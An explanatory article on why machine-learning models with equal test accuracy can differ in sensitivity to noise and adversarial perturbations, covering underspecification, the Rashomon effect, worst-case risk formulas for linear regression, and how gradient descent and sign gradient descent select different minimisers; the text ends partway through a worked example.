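# Why equally accurate models can differ in their sensitivity to corrupted inputs

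## Why one training objective can have many solutions

A machine-learning model is a rule with adjustable numbers, and training searches for values of those numbers that make the rule's predictions fit a set of examples. Many different settings often fit equally well, so two models can score the same on ordinary test data but respond very differently to a blurred photograph or a deliberately altered input. Some of that difference comes from parts of the input that do not matter for the task. The examples do not limit how much weight a model gives those parts, and the weight has no visible effect until those parts change.

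The simplest setting in which this happens is linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression*, a textbook chapter, takes house prices as its example: the predicted price is one weight times the floor area, plus another weight times the age of the house, plus a fixed offset. Leaving the offset aside, a linear model with d inputs computes

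f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd.

Each weight is how much the prediction changes when its input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed, so it measures the prediction's sensitivity to that input.

Choosing the weights requires a penalty for wrong predictions, called a loss. Regression usually uses the squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the true value, or target. The ½ only cancels a 2 in the calculus. Because the error is squared, a prediction that is off by 3 gets nine times the penalty of one that is off by 1. Training data are the examples that set the weights, and test data are further examples from the same source that the developer holds back to check the result. The average loss on either set estimates the standard risk, which is the model's expected loss on uncorrupted inputs. A minimiser is a setting of the weights that makes the standard risk as small as possible.

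### Two inputs, one of them always zero

Suppose the target is y = 2·x1, and a second input, x2, equals 0 in every example. A linear model with weights (2, 0) gives the right answer every time. So do models with weights (2, 10), (2, −3) and (2, 1000), because the second weight is always multiplied by 0. All of them have a standard risk of zero, and a larger test set from the same source would not separate them. Now suppose x2 changes by 0.5, perhaps because a sensor that always read zero develops a fault. The output of the model with weights (2, 10) changes by 5, while that of the model with weights (2, 0) stays the same.

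In this example, x1 is a relevant input because a wrong weight on it raises the standard risk. The input x2 is irrelevant, meaning that it is always zero in the data, so its weight does not affect the standard risk.

A column of zeros is easy to find and delete, but in practice the irrelevant part is more often a combination of inputs that each look useful. Let x2 be an exact copy of x1, as when two instruments record the same quantity, and let the target again be 2·x1. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (12, −10) now all predict perfectly. Neither column is zero, but the difference x1 − x2 always is, and that difference is the irrelevant input. Inputs that can replace one another like this are called redundant. With weights of 12 and −10, the two large contributions mostly cancel as long as the copies stay equal. If x2 alone rises by 0.5, the output falls by 5.

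In general, as Dive into Deep Learning explains, the least-squares problem has a single solution only if no input column is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise infinitely many weight vectors reach the same minimum loss, just as a system of equations has many solutions when it has too few independent equations for its unknowns. This also happens whenever there are more inputs than training examples. In that case, however, the weights are free only on the training data. Fresh test data may vary in directions that the training data missed, and poorly chosen weights would then produce test errors. When an input is irrelevant in the sense used here, the test data do not vary in that direction either.

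A useful way to sort these solutions is by weight norm, the length of the weight vector. The usual choice is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is 2 for (2, 0) and about 10.2 for (2, 10). The minimum-norm solution is the minimiser with the smallest weight norm. When x2 is always zero, that is (2, 0). When x2 is a copy of x1, it is (1, 1), which weights the two inputs equally and gives no weight to their difference, x1 − x2.

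### Random noise and worst-case change

How much a stray weight reduces accuracy depends on how the inputs change, and researchers measure this in two ways. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) define corruption robustness as an image classifier's average accuracy over a range of corruptions not designed for that classifier, such as sensor noise, fog or motion blur. They contrast it with adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst case, a small change tailored to the classifier within a fixed size limit.

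Adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input of the two-input model, while keeping the target the same, raises the expected loss from zero to 0.02 for the weights (2, 0) and to 0.52 for (2, 10).

For the worst case, let ε be the largest permitted size of the change, measured as the ℓ2 length of the vector of changes Δx. The adversarial risk is the expected loss when each input is changed in the worst way within that limit:

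R(w) = E[ max over ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε of ½(f(x + Δx) − y)² ].

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the worst change is chosen separately for each input. With ε = 0.5, this change moves the first model's output by 1 and the second's by about 5.1. The losses are 0.5 and 13, the same 1-to-26 ratio as under random noise.

The model with weights (2, 0) is less sensitive, but it still has to use x1 to predict anything, so a corrupted x1 will cause errors in its predictions. A real change in x1 would also change the correct answer, but the definition keeps the original target because it treats the change as an error in the input. This convention is reasonable when ε is small and harder to defend when ε is large.

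### Signals as sums of waves

Photographs and sound recordings have no column that is always zero, but their irrelevant inputs are easier to find when each signal is written as a sum of regular waves, each with its own strength. In an image, a slow wave is a gradual shift from light to dark across the picture, and a fast one is a fine checkerboard. Here, a frequency means the strength of one of these waves, with low frequencies for slow waves and high frequencies for fast ones. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) uses a version of this called the discrete cosine transform, which can be undone exactly. A linear model gives the same output from the waves as from the pixels, provided its weights are converted too. In an image of two pixels, the low frequency is, up to scaling, the sum of the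 pixels, and the high frequency is their difference. If the two pixels are always equal, the high frequency is always zero, and the image is equivalent to the earlier example of the copied input.

Real images come close to this. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so most of an image's energy (the sum of the squared strengths) is in the low frequencies. The high frequencies still have a little energy, so the example is only approximately true of real images. If x2 varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the weights (2, 10) would no longer be a minimiser, but their standard risk would be only 0.005. On a finite test set with any noise in it, that could easily be indistinguishable from the minimum.

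### From the Rashomon effect to underspecification

Statisticians noticed such ties long before anyone worried about corrupted images. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named the phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that Breiman quoted an earlier remark, made by McCullagh and Nelder in 1989, that data will often point almost equally to several models.

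In Breiman's main example, an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best regression equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 candidates, and generally many of them come within 1 per cent of the lowest error. He wrote out three examples of equations that might tie, and they share almost no variables. He also reported training a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with different random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

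Breiman was troubled by the problem of interpretation. If equally good equations differ in which variables they show to be important, a scientist cannot rely on any one of them to explain how nature works. Breiman did not ask whether the equations would stay accurate on corrupted inputs, but the multiplicity he described makes that question possible.

A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose loss lies within a small tolerance of the best. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) say the tolerance is typically a 1 to 3 per cent drop in accuracy. They also point out that when an attack succeeds against one model, the model's operator can switch to another in the set, which the same attack may not fool. This works only because equally accurate models can differ in their vulnerability to an attack. However,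 disclosing more models from the set also leaks more about the training data.

Rudin attributes the effect to noise in the outcomes, and expects less of it in tasks such as image recognition, where the image determines the label. This seems to explain one source of ties, but not all of them. Noisy outcomes make it harder to distinguish models that make different predictions on ordinary data. But the target y = 2·x1 has no noise and still has infinitely many minimisers, because the weights can change freely in a direction along which the data never vary. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, argues that the effect is stronger in models with many more adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. By his account, the range of equally good models widened over the past decade as accuracy improved.

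D'Amour and 39 colleagues introduced the term underspecification for this practical problem in 2020. The journal version, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022), calls the full procedure for training and validating a model a pipeline. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. In the paper's experiments, which extended the idea well beyond regression, models that differed only in their random seed behaved differently under stress tests. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the problem as a gap between the requirements people have in mind and the ones the pipeline enforces. In the two-input example, people want the model not to react to x2, but the pipeline does not enforce this.

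Underspecification and the Rashomon effect are closely related but differ in where one looks for disagreement between models. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) note that work on the Rashomon effect does not refer to data from outside the training distribution. They use "underspecification" for models that agree on data from the training distribution but disagree on other data. Even work on conflicting predictions usually counts the conflicts on ordinary data, where the weights (2, 0) and (2, 10) would show no multiplicity.

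The number of near-optimal models that training produces is a poor guide to how differently those models behave. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. It compared how many near-optimal models each pool contained, how often those models disagreed on individual inputs, and how far they relied on different features when they agreed. These three measures did not rise and fall together. Varying the starting weights, for example, often produced fewer near-optimal models that disagreed more. None of the three directly measures sensitivity to corrupted inputs.

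Which differences between models matter depends on the purpose. Teney and colleagues want models that rely on different meaningful features, so they designed their method to avoid models that differ only in directions in which natural images never vary. Those models make identical predictions on every natural input, so the differences between them are unhelpful for this purpose. But these are the differences that matter to someone concerned with sensor noise or an attacker, because both can change an image in ways that natural images never vary.

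Ma and colleagues compare models trained with different algorithms that reach similar test accuracy but differ in robustness. To explain the gap, they build a regression problem in which the target depends only on some frequencies and the data has exactly zero energy at the rest. They argue that training constrains how a model uses relevant information, because mistakes there raise the loss, but leaves its use of irrelevant information "under-constrained". One minimiser of the loss puts zero weight on every irrelevant frequency, while others have nonzero weights there that contribute nothing on clean data but distort the output when those frequencies are disturbed.

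This is narrower than underspecification in general, which also covers models that rely on different useful patterns, including non-robust features, which are predictive but fragile. The narrower scope makes exact calculation possible, but it means the claim establishes only that sensitive minimisers exist alongside the insensitive one. Whether a training run ends at a sensitive one depends on the starting weights and the update rule.

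## Linear regression: equal error, unequal sensitivity

Ma and colleagues derive an exact formula for the damage that stray weights do in a linear model with Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs. The inputs vary independently around zero, each with its own variance σi², which is the average squared size of the input. Its square root σi, the standard deviation, is the input's typical size. An irrelevant input has variance zero. In their setting the inputs are frequencies, so the variances add up to the average energy of a signal.

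The target is a weighted sum of the inputs with no noise. Call the true weights w*. On each example, a model with weights w makes the error

e = Σ (wi − wi*)·xi,

where Σ means a sum over all inputs. The inputs are independent and average zero, so the cross-products cancel on average and the mean squared error is

s² = Σ σi²·(wi − wi*)².

The standard risk is half of this, ½s². A term in the sum is zero if the weight is correct or if the input never varies. The minimisers are therefore all the weight vectors with the true weights on the relevant inputs and any weights on the irrelevant ones.

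### The worst perturbation and its cost

Changing an input by Δx changes the output by Δx·w, the sum of each change times its weight, and the loss becomes ½(e + Δx·w)². An attacker who wants a large loss needs an output change that is as big as possible and has the same sign as the existing error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps its size at ‖Δx‖·‖w‖, which is at most ε‖w‖. The change reaches this cap only when Δx is parallel to w, so the worst perturbation is

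Δx = ±ε·w/‖w‖, with the sign of e.

The attacker therefore changes each input in proportion to its weight. For weights (2, 10) and ε = 0.5, the attacker moves x1 by about 0.10 and x2 by about 0.49.

The loss under this perturbation is ½(|e| + ε‖w‖)², which expands to ½e² + ε‖w‖·|e| + ½ε²‖w‖². The first term averages ½s² and the last is the same for every example. For the middle term, e is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs, so it is Gaussian too, with standard deviation s. The average absolute value of such a quantity is √(2/π)·s, or about 0.80s. The adversarial risk is therefore

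R(w) = ½s² + ε·√(2/π)·s·‖w‖ + ½ε²‖w‖².

The first term is the model's error without the perturbation, and the third is the effect of the perturbation alone. The middle term arises because the attacker always pushes the prediction in the direction of its existing error. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) gives the same formula without the factor of ½, and shows that the simpler expression ½(s + ε‖w‖)² overstates the risk by at most about 11 per cent.

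At a minimiser, s is zero and only ½ε²‖w‖² remains. The relevant weights contribute the same amount to ‖w‖² in every minimiser, so minimisers differ in risk only because of their irrelevant weights. The minimiser with the lowest risk has all its irrelevant weights equal to zero, and is therefore the minimum-norm solution. A larger ε raises the risk of every minimiser by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

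This ranking does not depend on Gaussian inputs or noise-free targets. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that the worst-case squared error on any example is (|y − f(x)| + ε‖w‖)², whatever the distribution of the data. Minimisers that differ only on irrelevant inputs make identical errors on clean examples, so the one with the smaller norm has the lower adversarial risk. In general, the adversarial risk lies between one and two times the sum of the standard risk and ½ε²‖w‖².

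The minimum-norm solution is the most robust minimiser, but it is not always the most robust linear model. Slightly smaller weights cause some error on clean data and reduce the effect of a perturbation. Applied to the relevant inputs, a result of Scetbon and Dohmatob gives the point at which this trade starts to pay. The true weights have the lowest adversarial risk of any linear model as long as ε is no larger than

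√(2/π)·‖w*‖ / √(Σ wi*²/σi²).

With a single relevant input, this limit is 0.8 of its standard deviation. Relevant inputs with large weights and small variances bring it down.

Ma and colleagues compare training algorithms at a perturbation size far beyond this limit. Their dataset has true weights of 5, 10 and 0 and variances of 0.01, 0.0025 and 0, so the limit is about 0.04. They set ε to √2, which makes the adversarial risk of a minimiser equal to its squared norm. This ε is about 13 times the typical length of an input. The best minimiser then has an adversarial risk of 125, while a model that always outputs zero has a risk of 0.25. *Robust Linear Regression: Phase-Transitions and Precise Tradeoffs for General Norms* (2023), a separate paper with a similar title, calls an attack small only if it is much shorter than an average input. The comparison between minimisers is still valid at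 ε = √2, but we can learn little about small perturbations from the absolute figures.

### Random noise

The damage from random noise depends on the same weight norm but is much smaller. Suppose we add independent noise with mean zero and variance v to every input. The output then changes by a random amount with variance v‖w‖². On average, the noise neither adds to the model's existing error nor offsets it, so there is no middle term, and the expected loss is ½s² + ½v‖w‖². For a minimiser, s = 0, so the expected loss is ½v‖w‖².

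In d dimensions, the average squared length of this noise is d·v. An attacker limited to the same squared length, ε² = d·v, causes a loss of ½d·v‖w‖², which is d times as much as the noise causes, or 3,072 times for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The gap arises because only the part of a perturbation that lies along w changes the output, and a random direction has on average 1/d of its squared length along w.

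The corresponding factor for classifiers is √d, because researchers usually measure a classifier's robustness as the length of the change needed to alter the predicted class. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves this for linear classifiers. It also covers an intermediate case, where the attacker chooses the worst change within a random set of m directions and the factor is √(d/m). An attacker limited to 1 per cent of the directions therefore needs a change about 10 times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, which may still be invisible on a large image. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 inputs, in which a linear classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change. A model can therefore do well in a test with random noise even though a small deliberate change would defeat it.

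Noise added only to the irrelevant inputs increases the loss by ½v times the sum of their squared weights. The earlier loss of 0.52 for the weights (2, 10) consists of 0.5 from noise in x2 and 0.02 from noise in x1. Adding noise to one group of inputs at a time therefore separates the effect of weights on irrelevant inputs from the sensitivity that any accurate model must have.

### Redundant inputs and cancelling weights

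The formula also shows how much large weights that cancel can increase the expected loss on noisy inputs. In the earlier example of a copied input, if the target is x1, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including (1, 0), (½, ½) and (101, −100). Their squared norms are 1, 0.5 and 20,201. With noise of variance 0.01 in each input, the expected losses are 0.005, 0.0025 and 101.

We can explain the differences in sensitivity by replacing the two inputs with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2 to preserve lengths. The sum carries all the information, and every minimiser gives it a weight of 1/√2, which contributes 0.5 to the squared norm. The difference is irrelevant to the prediction, but its weight contributes 0.5 for (1, 0), 0 for (½, ½) and 20,200.5 for (101, −100).

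The weights (½, ½) do better than (1, 0) for the same reason that averaging two instruments' readings is better than using one. With k copies, the minimum-norm solution gives each a weight of 1/k, and its squared norm is also 1/k, so more redundancy makes the best minimiser less sensitive. Other minimisers can be sensitive without limit, because their cancelling weights can be arbitrarily large.

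Cancelling weights make a model more sensitive only when a corruption affects the copies differently. If both inputs rise by 0.5, the output rises by 0.5 in all three models. In an image, a uniform change in brightness would not reveal the third model's greater sensitivity, but independent noise in each pixel would.

Ma and colleagues make the same connection for a signal of three pixels whose highest frequency is always zero. The middle pixel then equals the average of the outer two, so adding any multiple of the pattern (1, −2, 1) to the weights doesn't change the predictions. The pattern is perpendicular to the minimum-norm solution, so by Pythagoras's theorem, adding a multiple of length c to that solution raises its squared norm by c².

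They point out that an irrelevant frequency guarantees redundancy among the pixels, but pixels can also be redundant without one. If someone shuffles the pixels the same way in every image, each pixel can still be computed from the other two, but the irrelevant combination of pixels may no longer correspond to a single frequency.

### Inputs that are nearly irrelevant

Some real datasets contain inputs that are completely irrelevant. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the pixels near the edge of the image are never active. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) adds a vector k·u to the weights of a linear classifier that separates the digits 3 and 7. The vector u lies along directions in which the images do not vary. Changing k does not affect the classifier's performance on natural images, but increasing it makes the classifier more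 vulnerable to small changes along u.

More often an input varies a little. If input j has a small standard deviation σj and a true weight of zero, then a weight of wj on it adds ½σj²wj² to the standard risk. Someone who tolerates an extra error of τ, or cannot detect it, therefore permits any weight up to

√(2τ)/σj.

In the earlier example of an input that varies slightly, σj = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, so the limit is 10. In the adversarial risk, a weight at this limit adds τ·(ε/σj)² to the last term. With ε = 0.5, that is 12.5, or 2,500 times the tolerated error τ. This multiplier depends on the perturbation's size relative to the input's natural variation. A corruption that keeps the input within its usual range does little harm, because the standard risk already limits the model's errors there.

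The same calculation describes the shape of the Rashomon set for linear regression. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that the set is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, centred on the best-fitting weights. Its width in each direction is inversely proportional to how much the data vary in that direction. As the variation in one direction shrinks to zero, the ellipsoid stretches along that direction into the unbounded set of minimisers described above.

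Classifiers can tolerate even more, since they make an error only when an example falls on the wrong side of the boundary. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, calculate the effect of tilting the boundary towards a direction of low variance. In their example, the variance is 1 in the original direction and one millionth in the other. Turning the weights from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2 per cent of the data. They conclude that if the data have directions of little or no variance, any linear classifier has a counterpart that performs the same or almost the same and has adversarial examples of arbitrary strength.

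### Fewer examples than inputs

The derivation so far uses the standard risk, as if the developer had unlimited data. With n training examples and d > n input features, the training inputs have no component along at least d − n orthogonal directions, and the minimum-norm solution puts zero weight on those directions.

Setting the weights in the empty directions to zero can cause errors on new data, because the true weights there may not be zero. Ribeiro and Schön show that, without noise in the targets, the minimum-norm solution equals the true weights with the part in the empty directions removed. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and there are half as many examples as inputs, the solution keeps on average half of the squared norm of the true weights. This makes it less sensitive to corruption, but also less sensitive than it should be to real changes in the input.

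*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) nevertheless shows that, of all linear models, the minimum-norm solution among those that fit the training examples exactly has the lowest adversarial risk on those examples. This holds for every perturbation size up to a threshold that depends on the data. Beyond the threshold, a model that does not fit the examples exactly has lower adversarial risk. In the paper's experiments, the threshold rises with the number of inputs per example. The result covers worst-case changes to the training inputs and does not guarantee a low adversarial risk on new ones.

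Noise in the targets can require even larger weights. A model that fits noisy targets exactly has to reproduce the noise, and it needs large weights to do so in directions where the training inputs vary only slightly. Even the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest weights that fit the data, can then have large weights. In Ribeiro and Schön's formula for its expected squared norm, noise adds a term that grows as the variation in any of the occupied directions shrinks.

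### Noisy targets and exact fits

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, ask whether any model that fits noisy training data exactly can avoid this. They cite two earlier results on linear models. Donhauser and colleagues (2021) found that the minimum-norm solution has a higher adversarial risk than solutions fitted with a penalty on the weights, and Hao and Zhang (2024) showed that its adversarial risk can grow without limit while its standard risk approaches the best possible value. Both results concern only the minimum-norm solution, so another exact fit might do better.

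Peng and Yang rule this out in a nonlinear setting. The true function can be any function of a given smoothness, the inputs are spread over a d-dimensional unit cube, and the targets contain Gaussian noise. They study the minimax risk, which is the lowest error that a method can guarantee across all such functions. Earlier work had established that, by this measure, the best exact fit approaches the true function on clean inputs at the same rate as the best method of any kind.

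When a model fits n training examples in d dimensions exactly, perturbations of size r add a term proportional to n·r^d to its risk, as long as n·r^d is small. At every training input, the model's output equals the true value plus that example's noise. If a new input lies within r of a training input, an attacker can move it there, and the prediction then includes all of that noise. The chance that a training input is this close is roughly n·r^d. Once r reaches about n^(−1/d), a training input is usually within reach, and the risk no longer goes to zero as n grows.

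For slightly larger r, many training inputs are within reach, and the attacker can pick the one with the most noise. The risk then rises with the logarithm of n·r^d and eventually exceeds that of a model that always outputs zero. For a fixed perturbation size, more data therefore increases the risk, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". Fitting the training targets only approximately does not prevent this increase if the errors stay within a constant multiple of the noise level. The allowed error must grow roughly with √(log n).

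Their simulations with a single input variable agree with this. They compared ordinary local polynomial regression, which smooths over the noise, with a version that fits every training point exactly. With 80 examples and no perturbation, the median error was 0.072 for the smoothing method and 0.093 for the exact fit. With perturbations of 0.05, on inputs between −2 and 2, the median errors were 0.158 and 0.827. For a different true function and perturbations of 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 lowered the smoothing method's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the exact fit's error from 1.233 to 2.246.

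They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the training data, its error on clean test data rose by 14 per cent, while its error under perturbations of 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042.

Peng and Yang conclude that networks that fit their training data this closely cannot be optimally robust, whatever their architecture. The argument is weaker for image classifiers, because the critical size n^(−1/d) rises steeply with the number of inputs, d. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.01 for two inputs and about 0.4 for ten. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 inputs, it is above 0.99, which is nearly the full range of a pixel, and the extra term is practically zero at the perturbation sizes usual for images. Peng and Yang note that more dimensions help. However, the theorem assumes that inputs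 fill the cube evenly, and real images do not. Their effective number of dimensions may therefore be much lower, but the theorem gives no estimate of it.

This mechanism also differs from stray weights on irrelevant inputs because it requires noise in the targets and affects every exact fit. In the noise-free linear problem, one exact fit has no stray weights.

### Other limits on the perturbation

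So far, ε has limited the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, but other limits are just as natural. An ℓ∞ limit lets every input change by up to ε. In an image, for example, each pixel could become slightly lighter or darker. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes, so a few inputs can change a lot if the rest change little.

The derivation stays the same except for the step that uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The largest change in output is now ε times the dual norm of the weights, defined as

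‖w‖* = the maximum of Δx·w over all Δx of size at most 1,

where the limit in question measures the size. The dual of the ℓ2 norm is the ℓ2 norm itself. For an ℓ∞ limit the dual is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker moves every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. For an ℓ1 limit it is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute weight, because the attacker spends everything on the most heavily weighted input. In the formula for the adversarial risk, the dual norm replaces ‖w‖, and a minimiser's risk becomes ½ε² times its squared dual norm.

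This can change which minimiser is best. For example, suppose x2 is half of x1 and the target is x1. The table gives the largest change in output when ε = 1 for three pairs of weights that all fit perfectly.

| Weights | ℓ2 limit | ℓ∞ limit | ℓ1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | **1.00** | 1.00 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | **0.89** | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| (⅔, ⅔) | 0.94 | 1.33 | **0.67** |

Each pair is the best minimiser for one of the limits (in bold). The combination x1 − 2·x2 is always zero, and only the pair (0.8, 0.4) gives it no weight. So of the three norms, the rule that the best minimiser puts zero weight on every irrelevant combination holds only for ℓ2. A single input that is always zero should still get zero weight under all three limits, because weight on it can never lower the norm. The ℓ2 norm is also the only one of the three that stays the same after a switch from pixels to frequencies.

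The classification version of this result is older. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) takes it from a textbook on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal and colleagues. Suppose a linear boundary can separate the training examples. Among the boundaries that classify every example with at least a fixed margin, the one that withstands the largest perturbation has the smallest weights, measured in the dual of the norm used for the perturbation. A developer who wants the most robust classifier must therefore first decide which kind of perturbation matters.

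The ℓ1 norm of the weights can be much larger than their ℓ2 norm when there are many inputs. In an example from Ribeiro and Schön, each of m inputs contains a weak trace of the target plus noise, and the model gives each a weight of 1/√m. As m grows, the noise averages out and the standard risk, measured as expected squared error, falls as 1/m. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is always 1, but their ℓ1 norm is √m. If the change to the inputs has a fixed ℓ∞ limit, the adversarial risk therefore grows at least in proportion to m, even as the standard risk goes to zero. Part of this growth comes from the set-up, because the individual inputs get smaller as m grows but the permitted change to each stays the same.

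### Data and attacks with unequal scales

In practice, some inputs are easier to corrupt than others. Scetbon and Dohmatob study an attack that can change the first of two inputs by up to r√m but the second only by up to r/√m. Both inputs have variance 1, and the true weights are (1/√m, 1). So the first input has little influence on the target but is very easy to corrupt.

With m = 100 and r = 1, the true weights are (0.1, 1), and their adversarial risk is 0.505. The weights (0, 1), which ignore the first input, have a standard risk of 0.005 and an adversarial risk of about 0.018. Shrinking both true weights by the same factor does not bring adversarial risk this low, because it reduces the useful weight on the second input along with the harmful weight on the first. As m grows, the best model's adversarial risk goes to zero, while that of every scaled-down version of the true weights stays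 above a fixed level. In this problem, plain gradient descent starting from zero passes only through these scaled-down versions.

Unequal variances in the data matter in a similar way. For ℓ∞ attacks on independent inputs, Scetbon and Dohmatob find the weights that minimise their approximation to the adversarial risk. Their solution shrinks each true weight towards zero by an amount inversely proportional to the input's variance, stopping at zero. Suppose two inputs have variances of 1 and 0.01, both true weights are 1, and the attacker can change each input by 0.5. The resulting weights are about 0.94 and 0. They raise the standard risk from zero to about 0.007 and lower the adversarial risk from 0.5 to about 0.16. The second input helps to predict the target, but it varies so little that a robust model does better without it.

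## How the training algorithm picks one solution

Gradient descent (GD) changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. In the regression problem with independent inputs, the slope for weight i is σi²·(wi − wi*), the variance of its input times the weight's error. After a step of size η, the error that remains is

(1 − ησi²)·(wi − wi*).

For a relevant input and a small enough η, the error shrinks by the same factor at every step, and the weight approaches its true value. An irrelevant input has variance zero, so the slope for its weight is zero and the weight never changes. Ma and colleagues conclude that GD ends with the true weights on the relevant inputs and the starting weights on the irrelevant ones.

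When inputs are redundant, a combination of the weights stays fixed during training. In the earlier example, x2 is a copy of x1 and the target is 2·x1. The loss always has the same slope with respect to both weights, so training changes them by equal amounts and the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), the minimum-norm solution, while a run that starts at (11, −11) ends at (12, −10).

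The same argument works for a finite training set. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) points out that the slope is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so GD can only move the weights in directions in which those inputs vary. If the training loss goes to zero, GD arrives at the minimiser closest to its starting point in ℓ2 distance. Changing the step size does not change which minimiser it reaches, and neither does estimating the slope from small batches, as SGD does. If GD starts at zero, the closest minimiser is the minimum-norm solution, and GD with momentum reaches the same one.

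### Starting weights and the number of inputs

Developers usually draw the starting weights at random. If each has mean zero and variance q, an irrelevant weight adds q, on average, to the squared norm of the final weights. If nearly all of the d inputs are irrelevant, the leftover starting weights add about ½ε²·d·q to the adversarial risk. Ma and colleagues give this estimate and warn that the risk can be large when there are many irrelevant frequencies.

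The estimate grows with d only if q stays fixed, but common initialisation schemes reduce q as d grows. The scheme that He and colleagues proposed in 2015 sets the variance q to 2/d. The product d·q is then 2 for any number of inputs, and the leftover weights add about ε². For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, a fixed standard deviation of 0.1 would instead add about 15ε². Ma and colleagues refer to He's scheme when they argue that starting weights are close to zero.

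This holds for a fixed limit on the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the expected damage still grows in proportion to d under He's scheme, because the ℓ1 norm of the weights grows with √d.

In a linear model, the developer can avoid the problem by starting every weight at zero, as Ma and colleagues suggest, because there are then no stray initial weights for gradient descent to preserve.

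### Why sign gradient descent moves irrelevant weights

Adam keeps a running average of recent slopes for each weight and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares. If Adam used only the current slope, it would divide that slope by its own absolute value, leaving only the sign. This simplified method is sign gradient descent (signGD), which moves every weight up or down by the same amount, η. Ma and colleagues use signGD as a simplified model of Adam and RMSProp, although it is not a good way to train deep networks. They cite an earlier analysis in which Adam and RMSProp follow the path of signGD as the step size goes to zero.

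SignGD changes every weight by the same amount at each step, so it can reach a different minimiser from GD. In the earlier table of perfect fits, x2 was half of x1 and the target was x1, so the slope of the loss for the second weight is always half the slope for the first. Starting from zero, GD moves the weights in a ratio of 2 to 1 and reaches (0.8, 0.4), while signGD moves them equally and reaches (⅔, ⅔). The signGD solution puts weight on the irrelevant combination x1 − 2·x2.

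Ma and colleagues work this out for the earlier three-pixel signal, whose highest frequency is always zero. As patterns across the pixels, its frequencies are

- low: (1, 1, 1)/√3
- middle: (1, 0, −1)/√2
- high: (1, −2, 1)/√6

Let e0 and e1 be the errors in the weights on the low and middle frequencies, and σ0² and σ1² the variances of those frequencies. The slopes for the three pixel weights are then

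A + B, A and A − B, where A = σ0²·e0/√3 and B = σ1²·e1/√2.

To find how far a step moves the weight on the high frequency, we multiply the three pixel values by 1, −2 and 1 and add the results. For gradient descent this gives (A + B) − 2A + (A − B) = 0, so the weight doesn't change.

For signGD, the result depends on which of A and B is larger in absolute value. If A is larger, all three slopes have the same sign, and 1 − 2 + 1 is again zero. If B is larger, the outer pixels' slopes have opposite signs and cancel, but the middle pixel still contributes, so the weight on the high frequency moves by 2η/√6, or about 0.82η, at every step. The loss does not depend on this weight. The weight moves only because signGD rounds each pixel's slope to +1 or −1, and the rounded slopes no longer cancel.

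The effect depends on the choice of coordinates. If the model had one adjustable weight per frequency instead of one per pixel, the slope for the high frequency's weight would be exactly zero, and signGD would not change that weight. GD follows the same path in both cases.

In frequency coordinates, signGD would even have an advantage over GD when a frequency is nearly, but not completely, irrelevant. Suppose the frequency has a variance of 0.0001 and a true weight of zero, and the step size is 0.01. GD needs about a million steps to shrink a stray starting weight by a factor of 2.7. SignGD would remove a stray weight of 0.02 in two steps.

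### A worked example

Ma and colleagues test the analysis on the dataset described earlier, with true weights of 5, 10 and 0 and variances of 0.01, 0.0025 and 0. The starting weights are 0.01, −0.01 and 0.02, and the step size is 0.01. A starts at about −0.029 and B at about −0.018, so A is initially larger in absolute value.

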